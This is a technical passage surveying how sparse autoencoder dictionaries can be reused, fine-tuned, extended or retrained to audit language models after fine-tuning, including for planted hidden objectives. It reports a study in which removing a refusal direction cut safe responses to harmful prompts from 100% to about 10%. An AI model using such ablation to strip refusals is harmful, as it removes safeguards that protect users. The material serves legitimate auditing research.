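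A dictionary trained on one model may not work on a separately trained one, because the axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary. Rotating every activation, and adjusting the weights that read and write them to match, would leave the model's outputs essentially unchanged. Each training run therefore settles into its own orientation. Suppose one model represents French text along the direction (1, 0) and another along (0, 1). A latent that reads along (1, 0) detects French in the first model, but in the second it misses French and fires on whatever that model represents along (1, 0).

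McCann's correction is to estimate the rotation and undo it. Both models read the same text, which gives two matrices of activations, $A_1$ and $A_2$, with one row per token. After subtracting the averages, the task is to find the rotation R that brings the second set as close as possible to the first:

$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert A_2 R - A_1 \rVert_F$$

The solution is $R = UV^\top$, where $U \Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $A_2^\top A_1$. Multiplying the second model's activations by $R$ before encoding them raised explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99.

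The individual latents did not recover nearly as well. After the rotation, the correlation between a latent's firing in one model and its firing in the other averaged only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer, so an auditor could not rely on the old labels. This limits the method as a way to share one dictionary among unrelated models, even though it seems to take almost no compute.

Also, the high explained variance after rotation may show only that the activations have the right mean and covariance. In a tiny test model, McCann fed a dictionary random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and the dictionary explained 94–98% of the noise's variance.

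The dictionaries may have learned very little. McCann used about 65,000 tokens for Pythia-70M and found that dictionary directions from different models matched with an average cosine similarity above 0.9 before any rotation. Learned directions could not match that closely if the models' axes differed by a random rotation. More likely, all the dictionaries started with the same random directions and barely changed. The evidence that direct transfer fails is still convincing, but the repair needs to be tested with well-trained dictionaries on larger models.

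Separately trained models seem to learn many of the same concepts. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, matched latents from dictionaries trained on different models and found highly correlated pairs. They call the features "weakly universal". Their approach requires a dictionary for each model.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) works around this with learned adapters that translate each model's activations into a shared space. A single dictionary of 32,768 latents, trained on shared activations from four model families, kept 93.8–98.8% of the benefit of separate dictionaries. It also worked for OLMo, which was not among the four. But the shared dictionary added more loss than the separate ones, and the percentages can make a meaningful difference look small because, like loss recovered, they use a baseline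 that replaces activations with zeros.

A dictionary can fail to transfer even between two checkpoints of the same training run. McCann compared Pythia-70M at steps 3,000 and 143,000 and got an explained variance of −0.86 without a rotation and 0.73 with one. This was a single comparison at one layer, but it is reason enough to recheck an early dictionary before relying on it at a later checkpoint.

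### Feature drift and old labels

Besides saving compute, reusing a dictionary keeps each latent as the same direction in both models, so an auditor can compare how it fires before and after fine-tuning. A new dictionary would not allow this comparison. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 latents on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data but different random seeds, and only 30% of the features were shared.

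Fine-tuning can change when existing features fire, so the same direction can take on a different role. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. The dictionary still reconstructs activations well because the directions remain useful. Previously, the usual explanation for why dictionaries transfer was that base and chat models have nearly the same activations.

To test their account, they ran base and chat models on the same 10 million tokens of web text and kept the tokens on which the two activations differed most, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. These were 13–17% of all tokens. They then computed two ratios:

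$$\text{explained ratio} = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_{\text{chat}} \rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}} \rVert^2} \qquad \text{intersection ratio} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|}$$

The explained ratio compares the dictionary's average error on the chat model's activations with the average distance between the two models' activations, both taken over tokens. It was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the dictionary captured some of what had changed. The intersection ratio is the number of latents that fire in both models on a token, divided by the number that fire in either. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each activation had 100 active latents, so the two models shared between about 18 and 67 of them.

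That turnover is large, but it does not prove that the latents changed meaning. The test used only the tokens where the models differed most, and a small change in an activation can also swap one latent for a similar one. A useful control would measure the turnover between two base-model activations that differ by the same amount.

Their study of refusal is more persuasive. Earlier research had found that a single direction largely controls whether chat models refuse harmful requests. Galichin and colleagues used a base dictionary to find the 64 latents that responded most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, in both the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. Only five latents appeared on both lists.

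They then combined the latents on each list to approximate the refusal direction. When they removed the chat list's approximation from the chat model's activations, the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts fell from 100% to about 10%, as it did when they removed the true refusal direction. Removing the base list's approximation only lowered it to about 70%. Adding the chat list's approximation made the model refuse about half of 100 harmless requests, compared with under 5% for the base list's. Some of the difference may come from formatting, because the chat model read the requests inside its usual template and the base model did not.

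An auditor who had picked out harm-related latents on the base model would have missed 59 of the 64 that mattered most in the chat model. Old labels therefore need to be rechecked against passages on which the latents fire in the changed model. An auditor can also use drift to find what fine-tuning altered, by running both models on the same prompts and listing the latents whose firing changed most. This requires no labels.

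### Behaviour that the old dictionary cannot represent

A base dictionary contains only directions that helped reconstruct the base model's activations on the dictionary's training text. If fine-tuning makes the model use a new direction, no latent represents it. Latents with similar directions may activate weakly, but the rest of the new direction's contribution ends up in the reconstruction error, where an auditor who reads only latents will not see it. This is a serious weakness because the audit is often about the behaviour that fine-tuning introduced.

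How often this happens is unclear. Galichin and colleagues cite studies on both sides. In some, features behind toxic personas and backtracking in step-by-step reasoning already existed in base models, and fine-tuning made use of them. In others, crosscoders (dictionaries trained on two models at once) found features for tool use and apologies that were specific to the fine-tuned model. Even in the refusal study, the best combination of 64 latents captured only about a quarter of the refusal direction, measured by squared length, although removing that combination had nearly the full effect.

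Wu and Che planted a fictional dessert brand in a test model. A base dictionary could well have latents for desserts and for advertising, and both might fire when the model promotes the brand. It could not have a latent for the brand itself, because the brand was not in the base model's training data. Whether an auditor notices the brand would depend on how strange the combination of dessert and advertising latents looks in context.

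A similar gap can arise when the base model already represents a concept from conversations but the dictionary's training text rarely contained it.

A team can look for such gaps without training anything. It can average the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, over prompts that produce the suspicious behaviour, do the same for similar ordinary prompts, and subtract one average from the other. If a large difference appears in the fine-tuned model but not in the base model, the dictionary is probably missing something that fine-tuning introduced. The team can then steer the model along that difference to see whether the behaviour changes.

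## Fine-tuning or extending an existing dictionary

When an old dictionary fits a changed model poorly, or leaves something important in its reconstruction error, a team can repair it instead of training a new one. In the Llama example, training the old dictionary on another 25 million tokens would take about 14 minutes, compared with about nine hours for a new one. However, a repair may restore reconstruction accuracy without restoring the individual latents that an auditor reads.

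### Continuing to train on the changed model

To fine-tune a dictionary, a team copies its weights, runs the changed model on text, and trains the copy on the new activations with the usual loss. Each token takes as much compute as in a new run, so fine-tuning saves compute only by needing fewer tokens. The latents also keep their index numbers, so the old labels can serve as starting hypotheses.

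Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, tested this on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B over five generations of training. In each generation, the current model generated about 5.1 million tokens, prompted with only the start-of-text token, and was then trained on that text to produce the next generation. Developers rarely train a model only on its own output, but doing so makes the effect easier to isolate, and training data increasingly includes text from language models.

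Any further training changes a model, so each generation has a control trained with the same settings and the same amount of fresh real text. The reported scores are differences from this control. By the fifth generation, perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

They applied the original models' dictionaries to every generation, once frozen and once fine-tuned on that generation's activations. For Pythia, they used three dictionary designs at layer 8 of 12, with widths from 4,096 to 65,536. For Gemma, they used dictionaries with 16,384 latents at layers 5, 12 and 19 of 26. The table summarises the results relative to the control.

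| Test | Frozen dictionary | Fine-tuned dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: reconstruction | Worse with each generation, most of all at the largest width | Mostly restored |
| Pythia: probes on the top 1, 2 or 5 latents | Worse with each generation | Still worse |
| Pythia: probes on all latents | Close to the control | Close to the control |
| Gemma: reconstruction | Stable at layer 5, moderately worse at layer 12, much worse at layer 19 | Nearly restored at all three layers |
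| Gemma: probes on the top latents | Worse at layer 12, no clear trend at layer 19 | Mostly restored at layer 12 |

The drift was largest at Gemma's late layer, where auditors often look for abstract concepts, but the Pythia probe results are more worrying. The fine-tuned dictionary still contained the information needed to recognise a review's sentiment or a person's profession, but spread it over more latents. The loss was greatest for probes on a single latent, which are the closest to how an auditor reads a dictionary. The two causal tests gave inconsistent results, and Chanin's audit had already found both unreliable.

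It is unclear whether fine-tuning caused the spread, because Pythia had become a much worse language model and may itself have represented these concepts less cleanly. A new dictionary trained on the fifth generation would have helped separate the two explanations, but Gupte and colleagues did not train one. They also ran only one series of generations per model. Gemma may have held up better partly because they trained it in a number format that can round very small weight updates to zero.

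### Why good reconstruction can hide scattered concepts

Gupte and colleagues explain how the two measures can come apart with a simplified dictionary, a linear autoencoder. It has no ReLU and no sparsity rule, its k directions are at right angles to each other, and its encoder is the transpose of its decoder W:

$$z = W^\top x, \qquad \hat{x} = Wz = WW^\top x$$

Now rotate the directions among themselves, so that W′ = WQ for some rotation Q. Since $QQ^\top$ is the identity matrix, the reconstruction stays the same:

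$$W'W'^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

The firing strengths, however, change to $z' = Q^\top z$. Take two latents, one for concealment and one for computer code, and rotate their directions by 45 degrees:

$$Q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad z'_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z'_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

| Text contains | Old latents (concealment, code) | New latents |
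|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Concealment only | (2, 0) | (1.41, −1.41) |
| Code only | (0, 2) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Both | (2, 2) | (2.83, 0) |

Both versions reconstruct every activation equally well. The old first latent identifies concealment perfectly. The new first latent fires equally on concealment alone and on code alone. The new second latent is zero when the text contains both concepts or neither. Thresholding either new latent alone classifies at most three of the four cases correctly. A classifier that uses both can compute $(z'_1 - z'_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which is the old concealment latent, and get all four right. The Pythia results follow the same pattern.

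The same simplified model explains why fine-tuning repairs reconstruction so easily. Suppose activations vary along a single direction, which a one-latent dictionary has learned. If further training of the language model turns that direction by 10 degrees, the frozen dictionary loses sin²(10°), or 3%, of the variance. At 30 degrees it loses 25%. Fine-tuning only has to turn the latent to match the new direction. With many latents, any set of directions that spans the right space gives the same reconstruction error, whether or not each latent keeps its old meaning.

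The proof covers only linear autoencoders, and real sparse autoencoders have some protection against such rotations. ReLU does not allow the negative firing strength in the second row of the table. The rotated dictionary also needs two latents to represent concealment alone, while the old one needed one, and sparsity rules discourage using the extra latent. The argument therefore shows that scattering is possible, but not that it happened in Pythia.

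Probing single latents after fine-tuning can detect this kind of scattering, which a probe on the whole dictionary cannot. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) upgrades published dictionaries by using a learned curve to set how strongly latents fire, in place of the original rule. This adds 20 parameters and takes 20.5 million tokens of fine-tuning, or about 22 minutes on one consumer GPU for Gemma-2-2B. On that model, it cut the squared error of a ReLU dictionary by 69%, but the gain was only 5% for a TopK dictionary and 1% for one with JumpReLU, which silences each latent below a learned threshold. The paper checked the latents with a probe on the full dictionary, which gives little evidence of whether single latents stayed readable.

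### Adding latents for what the dictionary misses

A team can also leave the old latents alone and train a small second dictionary on their errors. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, call this method SAE Boost. The frozen dictionary produces a reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the second dictionary reads the same activation but learns to predict the error:

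$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{res}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}})$$

Here σ is the sparsity rule, and the final reconstruction is $\hat{x} + \hat{e}$. The second decoder has no bias term, so it adds nothing when none of its latents are active.

The original dictionary, for Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on educational web pages. For each new kind of text, 1,024 latents were added and trained on a billion tokens, with about five of them active at a time. The table compares three ways to adapt the dictionary to Russian.

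| Method | Explained variance, Russian | L0, Russian | Explained variance, general text | L0, general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary | 45.5% | 57 | 72% | 50 |
| SAE Boost | 72.5% | 62 | 71.9% | 50 |
| 1,024 extra latents, trained inside the old dictionary | 74.1% | 71 | 70.8% | 52 |
| Fine-tuning the whole dictionary | 82.9% | 50 | 51.7% | 66 |

Fine-tuning everything gave by far the best fit to Russian but ruined the fit to general text. That matters less if the auditor keeps a copy of the original dictionary. The larger drawback is that the auditor would have to recheck every label on the fine-tuned copy.

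SAE Boost has a modest advantage over simply adding latents to the dictionary. The dictionary with added latents explained slightly more of the variance on Russian text, but used nine more latents per token. SAE Boost seems most useful when a team wants several additions at once. With additions for Russian, chemistry and United Nations debates switched on, the dictionary still explained 71.4% of the variance on Russian text and 71.3% on general text.

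The new latents also look informative. Written explanations were slightly better at predicting when the chemistry latents fire than when the original ones do, although the two groups were scored on different text. One new latent fires on oxygen in chemical contexts, while the closest old latents fire on numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk.

SAE Boost saves less compute than its size suggests, because every token must still pass through the language model and the frozen dictionary. In the Llama example, that takes about 9 GFLOP per token, compared with 13 for training a full dictionary. A short training run is also risky, because additions trained on fewer than 100 million tokens cut explained variance on general text by up to 31%, and the harm became negligible only after about 200 million. The saving on labels is much larger, since scoring 1,024 new labels by fuzzing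 costs about $7 at the 2024 price, compared with almost $900 for 131,072.

Koriagin and colleagues extended dictionaries to new text but not to modified models. The method should also work on a fine-tuned model, because any direction that fine-tuning introduced ends up in the first dictionary's reconstruction error, which the second dictionary is trained on. Training the second dictionary would require text on which the model shows the new behaviour.

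### Finding text that contains a rare feature

Additional training on general text does little to help a dictionary learn rare features, because a short fine-tuning run includes so few examples of them. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) instead fine-tuned a general dictionary on passages about a particular subject, which they found by searching a large collection for text similar to a small sample. They called the resulting dictionaries specialised sparse autoencoders.

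For physics, a search based on a 9,200-token sample retrieved 13.9 million tokens of text. Searching with vectors that represent each passage's meaning worked better than searching by keywords, especially when the test text had a different format from the sample. The dictionary fine-tuned on the retrieved text had latents linked to more of the rare physics words than one fine-tuned on general text.

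They also changed the loss to give more weight to badly reconstructed examples. For N examples with losses $L_i$, the tilted loss is

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

When t is close to zero, the tilted loss is close to the ordinary average, and as t grows it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. The average is 2, and training on it gives the last example a quarter of the weight. With t = 1, the tilted loss is 3.67 and the last example gets 95% of the weight. On physics text, written explanations predicted when latents would fire better after fine-tuning with the tilted loss than after ordinary fine-tuning. But anyone using this loss would first have to remove outlier tokens, because their huge errors would otherwise dominate training.

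The best evidence that specialisation helps comes from a test of spurious correlation removal on gender-skewed biographies. Muhamed and colleagues used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens, fine-tuned dictionaries for Pythia-70M on them, and removed the latents most responsible for the classifier's use of gender. Accuracy in the worst-performing group was 88.5% with the fine-tuned dictionaries and 76.0% with the general ones. Retraining the classifier afterwards nearly eliminated the difference (89.5% against 89.0%).

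SAE Boost, a successor to this work, avoids the damage that fine-tuning can do to the old latents. Both methods require examples to start from, so they help an auditor who already suspects something, but they would not reveal an unsuspected behavior, such as promoting an imaginary dessert.

### Starting from a smaller model's dictionary

Model families usually come in several sizes, and a small model's dictionary is cheaper to train. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, convert such a dictionary into a starting point for a larger model. They learn two affine maps, each a matrix multiplication plus a constant offset, between the residual streams of a small model A and a large model B:

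$$x_A \approx P_{\downarrow}x_B + c_{\downarrow}, \qquad x_B \approx P_{\uparrow}x_A + c_{\uparrow}$$

Training minimises the squared error of both maps, and also the error from mapping an activation to the other model and back. An activation from the large model can then go down to the small model, through the dictionary, and back up. Because the maps are affine, the whole route reduces to an ordinary sparse autoencoder for the large model:

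$$W'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}P_{\downarrow}, \qquad b'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}c_{\downarrow} + b_{\text{enc}}$$

$$W'_{\text{dec}} = P_{\uparrow}W_{\text{dec}}, \qquad b'_{\text{dec}} = P_{\uparrow}b_{\text{dec}} + c_{\uparrow}$$

The converted dictionary reconstructs activations poorly until it has trained further. Unexplained variance rose from 21% to 42% between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and from 17% to 52% between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. This is partly because the latents can only use as many dimensions as the smaller model has, which for Pythia is 512 of the larger model's 768.

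The mapped dictionary works much better as a starting point for further training. On Pythia-160M, further training reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less compute than training from random weights, even counting the compute for the maps. The maps needed 200 million tokens and about 1% of the compute of a full dictionary run on 4 billion tokens. For narrow dictionaries, the maps took more compute than they saved.

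These figures leave out the compute for training the small model's dictionary, which took 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. A full run on the larger model took 12 × 10¹⁶, and saving half of that is less than the small model's dictionary took. The method therefore reduces total compute only if someone has already published a dictionary for the small model. The figures also leave out the compute for running both language models, because they assume stored activations.

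Features transfer unevenly, which is a concern for an audit. Chen and colleagues found that latents for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while latents for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. They also transferred directions that steer a model towards a language. The German direction from Gemma-2-2B made 83% of the larger model's replies German, close to the 85% from that model's own direction. The Greek direction made only 4% of replies Greek, compared with 87% from the larger model's own. Languages that were rarer in web text generally transferred worse, and rare concepts may too. They used reconstruction to measure how much training the transfer saves, so it is not known whether the poorly transferred latents recover during the shorter training. Dead latents also carry over.

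All the model pairs came from the same family and shared a tokenizer, and the maps were trained only on web text. Web text rarely contains the markers that separate turns in a conversation, which is probably why steering chat models with transferred directions worked less well.

### Finishing with the model's own output error

The methods so far mostly train the dictionary to rebuild activations, although some parts of an activation affect the model's predictions far more than others. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* adds the effect on predictions to the loss, but only for the last 25 million tokens. For each batch, the program runs the model normally, runs it again with the reconstructions inserted, and measures how far apart the two sets of next-token probabilities are. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical:

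$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The program recalculates α for every batch and treats it as a constant when adjusting the weights. This keeps the two terms equal in size and their total on the scale of the original loss, so the old sparsity penalty still works.

The fine-tune reduced added loss by 20–50%. On Gemma-2-2B, it took about half as long as training with the combined loss from the start and matched or beat its results, except at the sparsest setting of 20 active latents. A rank-2 correction to the dictionary's weight matrices achieved more than half of the improvement, so much of the error seems to be simple.

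Each token takes about four times the usual compute, because the program runs two forward passes and a backward pass through the language model. For the Llama example, 25 million tokens would take about an hour, which adds roughly 12% to a nine-hour run. This step cannot use stored, shuffled activations, because the model has to process whole passages.

The effect on single latents depended on the kind of dictionary. In tests on Gemma-2-2B, ReLU dictionaries improved substantially on sparse probing and on RAVEL, the test of changing one fact at a time, but got worse at spurious correlation removal. TopK dictionaries improved slightly on both causal tests and got worse on RAVEL. The gain in sparse probing for ReLU dictionaries is the most believable of these changes because the causal tests are noisy.

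This makes the fine-tune a good choice when the auditor plans to insert reconstructions into the model, for example to trace how latents cause an answer. It is harder to justify for finding hidden features, because a feature that rarely affects predictions on the training text contributes almost nothing to the new term. A dormant objective could well be such a feature.

### Training one dictionary on two models

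Adapting an old dictionary gives the auditor latents for the changed model, but does not show directly which of them are new. A crosscoder trains on the base and chat models together. Each latent has one firing strength, computed from both models' activations, and a separate direction for each model:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{base}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{chat}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

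If a latent helps rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction should shrink to zero length. Auditors can therefore list latents with long chat directions and very short base directions as candidates for what fine-tuning introduced.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that most of the candidate chat-only latents were false in a crosscoder for Gemma-2-2B with the original L1 penalty. The penalty multiplies each latent's firing strength by the combined length of its directions in the two models. This can push a short but useful base direction to zero. It can also let a shared concept split into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire together. If the concept fires with strength 1 and has directions of length 1 in both models, the penalty is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 for one shared latent and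 1 + 1 = 2 for the split pair, so it does not discourage the split.

BatchTopK largely fixes both errors because it doesn't penalize length and because the split version would use up two of the limited number of active latents. With BatchTopK, most of the chat-only latents were specific to the chat model. They included separate latents for requests for harmful instructions, requests for stereotypes, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% of them fired mainly on the markers that structure a conversation.

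The crosscoder also captured much of the difference in behaviour between the base and chat models. Minder and colleagues replaced the base model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction of the chat model's activations, then ran the rest of the chat model on the result. This removed 59% of the difference in output over whole replies and 78% near the start. Using only the most chat-specific half of the candidates removed 50% near the start, while using the other half removed 6%.

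Training a crosscoder takes about twice as much compute as training a single dictionary of the same width, because it requires running two language models and training two encoders and two decoders. In the Llama example, this comes to roughly 19 GPU-hours for a billion tokens. The latents also need new labels, and the next version of the model needs another crosscoder. The method cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has undergone feature drift, although an auditor can detect that drift with the old dictionary alone.

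### Whether a shared atlas removes the need for training

Wu and Che designed their jointly trained dictionary, which they call a reference feature atlas, so that auditors could label it once and reuse it. After training it on 150 million tokens from four models, they froze it and attached a fifth model by fitting only a linear decoder. The atlas encodes the four original models' activations as latents, and the new decoder maps those latents to the fifth model's activations.

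Even with the atlas, a team still has to do some training for each new model. The attached decoder explained only 41% of the variance for Mistral and 27% for Qwen, compared with 47–69% for the models the atlas was trained on. Inserting its reconstructions added 0.27 to Mistral's loss and 1.04 to Qwen's. To capture the remaining variance, Wu and Che train a second sparse autoencoder on each new model's reconstruction errors, much as in SAE Boost. The latents of this second autoencoder need their own labels.

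The atlas also takes extra compute to use, because it requires activations from all four original models for any text the auditor wants to examine. A team could store the atlas's output for a fixed collection of text, but it would have to run each audit's prompts and replies through five models instead of one.

The second dictionary was the most useful part. Each of the two new models had three planted hidden objectives, and latents were ranked by how much more they fired on text that showed the objective than on similar ordinary text. In the second dictionary, a latent for the planted objective ranked first every time. On Mistral, the best such latent ranked 12th in a dictionary trained from scratch and 9th in a crosscoder. The second dictionary needed only a few hundred transcripts because the atlas had already accounted for most ordinary features. This is encouraging for any method that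 trains on errors. But an auditor reading the top 20 latents would have found the objective with all three methods, and the ranking required prompts that elicited the objective.

### Choosing between reuse, fine-tuning, extension and retraining

No study has compared all these options on the same changed model, so the rule below combines separate results. The times are for the Llama example, with one dictionary of 131,072 latents at layer 16. The fine-tuning figure of 25 million tokens is an assumption based on published fine-tunes that used 8 to 25 million tokens to adapt dictionaries while the model stayed the same.

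| What the team finds | What to do | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| The fit is close to that on the old model, and suspicious prompts produce no new error | Reuse the dictionary | 15 seconds to check |
| The fit is worse on most kinds of text | Fine-tune on 25 million tokens from the changed model | 14 minutes |
| The fit is good in general but poor on certain text or behaviour | Freeze the dictionary and add about 1,000 latents, with at least 200 million tokens of that text | 1.3 hours or more |
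| One-latent probes stay poor after fine-tuning, or the model was trained separately | Train a new dictionary on a billion tokens | 9 hours |

If a model was trained separately but a smaller related model has a good dictionary, the team can start training the new dictionary from the existing one. A crosscoder is worth the extra compute when the main question is what fine-tuning changed and the base model is available.

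The team should apply the rule layer by layer, starting with the late layers. After fine-tuning, it should compare one-latent probes with the same probes on the old model, and recheck the labels of any latents the audit relies on. Fine-tuning before retraining risks little because it takes less than 3% of the time that retraining does. Retraining first would discard labels that might still be usable.

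## Choosing which layers to train on

A team that has to train new dictionaries can save the most compute by training fewer of them. In the Llama example, training dictionaries of 131,072 latents at all 32 layers takes 220 GFLOP per token, while training a single one at layer 16 takes about 13. A team can avoid most of the extra compute by training at only a few layers, sharing one dictionary among similar layers, or initialising each layer's dictionary from a neighbouring layer's.

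### Training at a few layers

A dictionary trained on one layer can learn features from many layers because the residual stream is a running sum of the layers' outputs. For example, a dictionary trained at layer 16 can learn features that any of the first sixteen layers computed, but not features that appear only later or that one layer wrote and another erased before layer 16.

Early features can also become too small to learn. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik et al., 2024) confirmed that activations get longer on average from layer to layer. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 1 at layer 4, where activations have length 10, so it accounts for 1% of their squared length. If activations have length 50 by layer 16 and the feature has not grown, its share is 0.04%, and learning a latent for it would reduce the relative reconstruction error by only 1/25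 as much.

Most studies choose a layer between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the model, often by convention. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) placed their single-layer dictionaries at layer 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, about three-quarters of the way through, because earlier work had done so. Wu and Che used the layer at 60% of each model's depth, which they chose after pilot runs that tested reconstruction and interpretability. Latents for their planted objectives ranked first there, which shows that the layer was good enough for three objectives that the model expressed openly, but not that it is the best layer or a good one for behaviour that the model conceals.

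Two other studies tested the layers before training a dictionary. *PrivacyScalpel* (2025), which uses a dictionary to protect private information, chose its layer by probing, which means training a simple classifier on each layer's raw activations and comparing how well the classifiers detect a known concept. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) used activation patching, which copies the activation at one layer from one run of the model into another and measures how much the answer changes. It chose layer 9 of gemma-2b-it, halfway through the model, after patching on a selection of multiple-choice questions.

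Both tests are quick because they don't need a dictionary. The GPU from the earlier example takes about four seconds to run 100,000 tokens through Llama-3.1 8B. But both tests require naming a concept in advance, which an auditor can't do when looking for unexpected ones. The best substitute is probably to probe for several known concerns, such as deception and refusal, and to spread the dictionaries across layers in case the unexpected concepts are in layers the probes don't identify.

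There is little evidence about which layers contain audit-relevant features. In two Qwen3 models, the latents that steered the model towards refusal were past the halfway point. This favours later layers, although dictionaries also go stale fastest there. The final layer is a poor choice because its activations mostly represent the predicted next token. Three dictionaries seem a reasonable default, placed where Galichin and colleagues placed theirs, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of the depth. For Llama, they would take about 30 GFLOP per token, 86% less than dictionaries at every layer.

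A team that trains dictionaries on every layer can still make the early ones narrower. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) did this for a small eight-layer model, using 2,688 latents at each of the first two layers, 3,584 at each of the next three and 4,480 at each of the last three. The reasoning was that early layers mostly represent words and grammar, while later ones represent more abstract and entangled concepts. This takes about 18% fewer latents than using 4,480 at every layer.

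### How Group-SAE forms groups of layers

Neighbouring layers often have similar activations, so one dictionary may be able to serve several of them. Group-SAE, the method of Ghilardi and colleagues, decides which layers should share. It first runs 10 million tokens through the model and computes the angular distance between each token's activations at layers i and j:

$$d(x^i, x^j) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x^i \cdot x^j}{\lVert x^i \rVert_2\,\lVert x^j \rVert_2}\right)$$

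The distance is 0 if the activations point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. Averaging over tokens gives one distance for each pair of layers. The method uses angles because a latent's direction has a fixed length, so activations that point the same way tend to fire the same latents, even if the activations differ in size.

Next, the method puts every layer in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. It uses complete linkage, which defines the distance between groups X and Y as the distance between their two most dissimilar layers:

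$$D(X, Y) = \max_{i \in X,\; j \in Y} d(i, j)$$

This prevents long chains in which each layer resembles the next but the first and last have little in common.

Finally, the method chooses the number of groups, G. For each possible G, it takes the largest distance inside each group, $D_g$, and averages these to get the average maximum angular distance (AMAD). It then selects the smallest number of groups for which this average is below 0.2:

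$$\mathrm{AMAD}(G) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} D_g, \qquad \hat{G} = \min\{G \mid \mathrm{AMAD}(G) < 0.2\}$$

A distance of 0.2 is an angle of 36 degrees. Ghilardi and colleagues chose this threshold because reconstruction worsened faster beyond it. For Pythia-1B, five groups give an AMAD of 0.225 and six give 0.191, so the method selects six.

The rule limits only the average, so some groups can be much looser than others. Each group's own distance follows from the published averages. Going from eight groups to nine, for example, splits only layers 1 and 2. The sum of the distances falls from 8 × 0.139 = 1.11 to 9 × 0.100 = 0.90, so those two layers were about 0.21 apart. The same reasoning gives the rest:

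| Layers of Pythia-1B in the group | Largest distance inside the group |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.21 |
| 3–5 | 0.26 |
| 6–9 | 0.24 |
| 10–11 | 0.15 |
| 12–13 | 0.14 |
| 14–15 | 0.15 |

The first three groups all exceed 0.2, including the one in the middle of the model, where many auditors would look. Keeping every group below 0.2 would take nine groups.

### What grouping saves

Ghilardi and colleagues trained one dictionary for each group of layers on a billion activations, taking each token's activation from a randomly chosen layer in the group. They compared these dictionaries with ones trained on a single layer, also on a billion activations each. The table lists compute in units of 10¹⁸ operations.

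| Model | Layers | Groups | Compute, one per layer | Compute, grouped | Published saving | Saving with the last layer included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 6 | 1.34 | 0.77 | 42.5% | 35% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 9 | 4.73 | 2.21 | 53.3% | 50% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 6 | 12.48 | 5.77 | 53.7% | 48% |

The groups leave out the last layer, which needs its own dictionary. The published totals for grouping do not include that dictionary, so the final column corrects for this omission.

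Grouping does not reduce the work of generating activations, which limits how much it can save. In the Pythia-1B figures, training ten fewer dictionaries saves 12.48 − 5.77 = 6.71, or about 0.67 per dictionary. Sixteen dictionaries therefore take 10.74, which leaves 1.74 for generating the activations. That is 14% of the total without grouping and 30% with it. Even a single dictionary for the whole model would take 1.74 + 0.67 = 2.41, so grouping could save at most 81%. Nine groups and a separate last layer would save 32%.

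Grouping therefore helps most when dictionaries are wide. Suppose, for illustration, that Llama's 32 layers could share 12 dictionaries. The team would save 59% of the compute at a width of 131,072, but only about 40% at 16,384. It would save more money on labels than on compute, since scoring all the labels by fuzzing would cost about $11,000 instead of $28,000.

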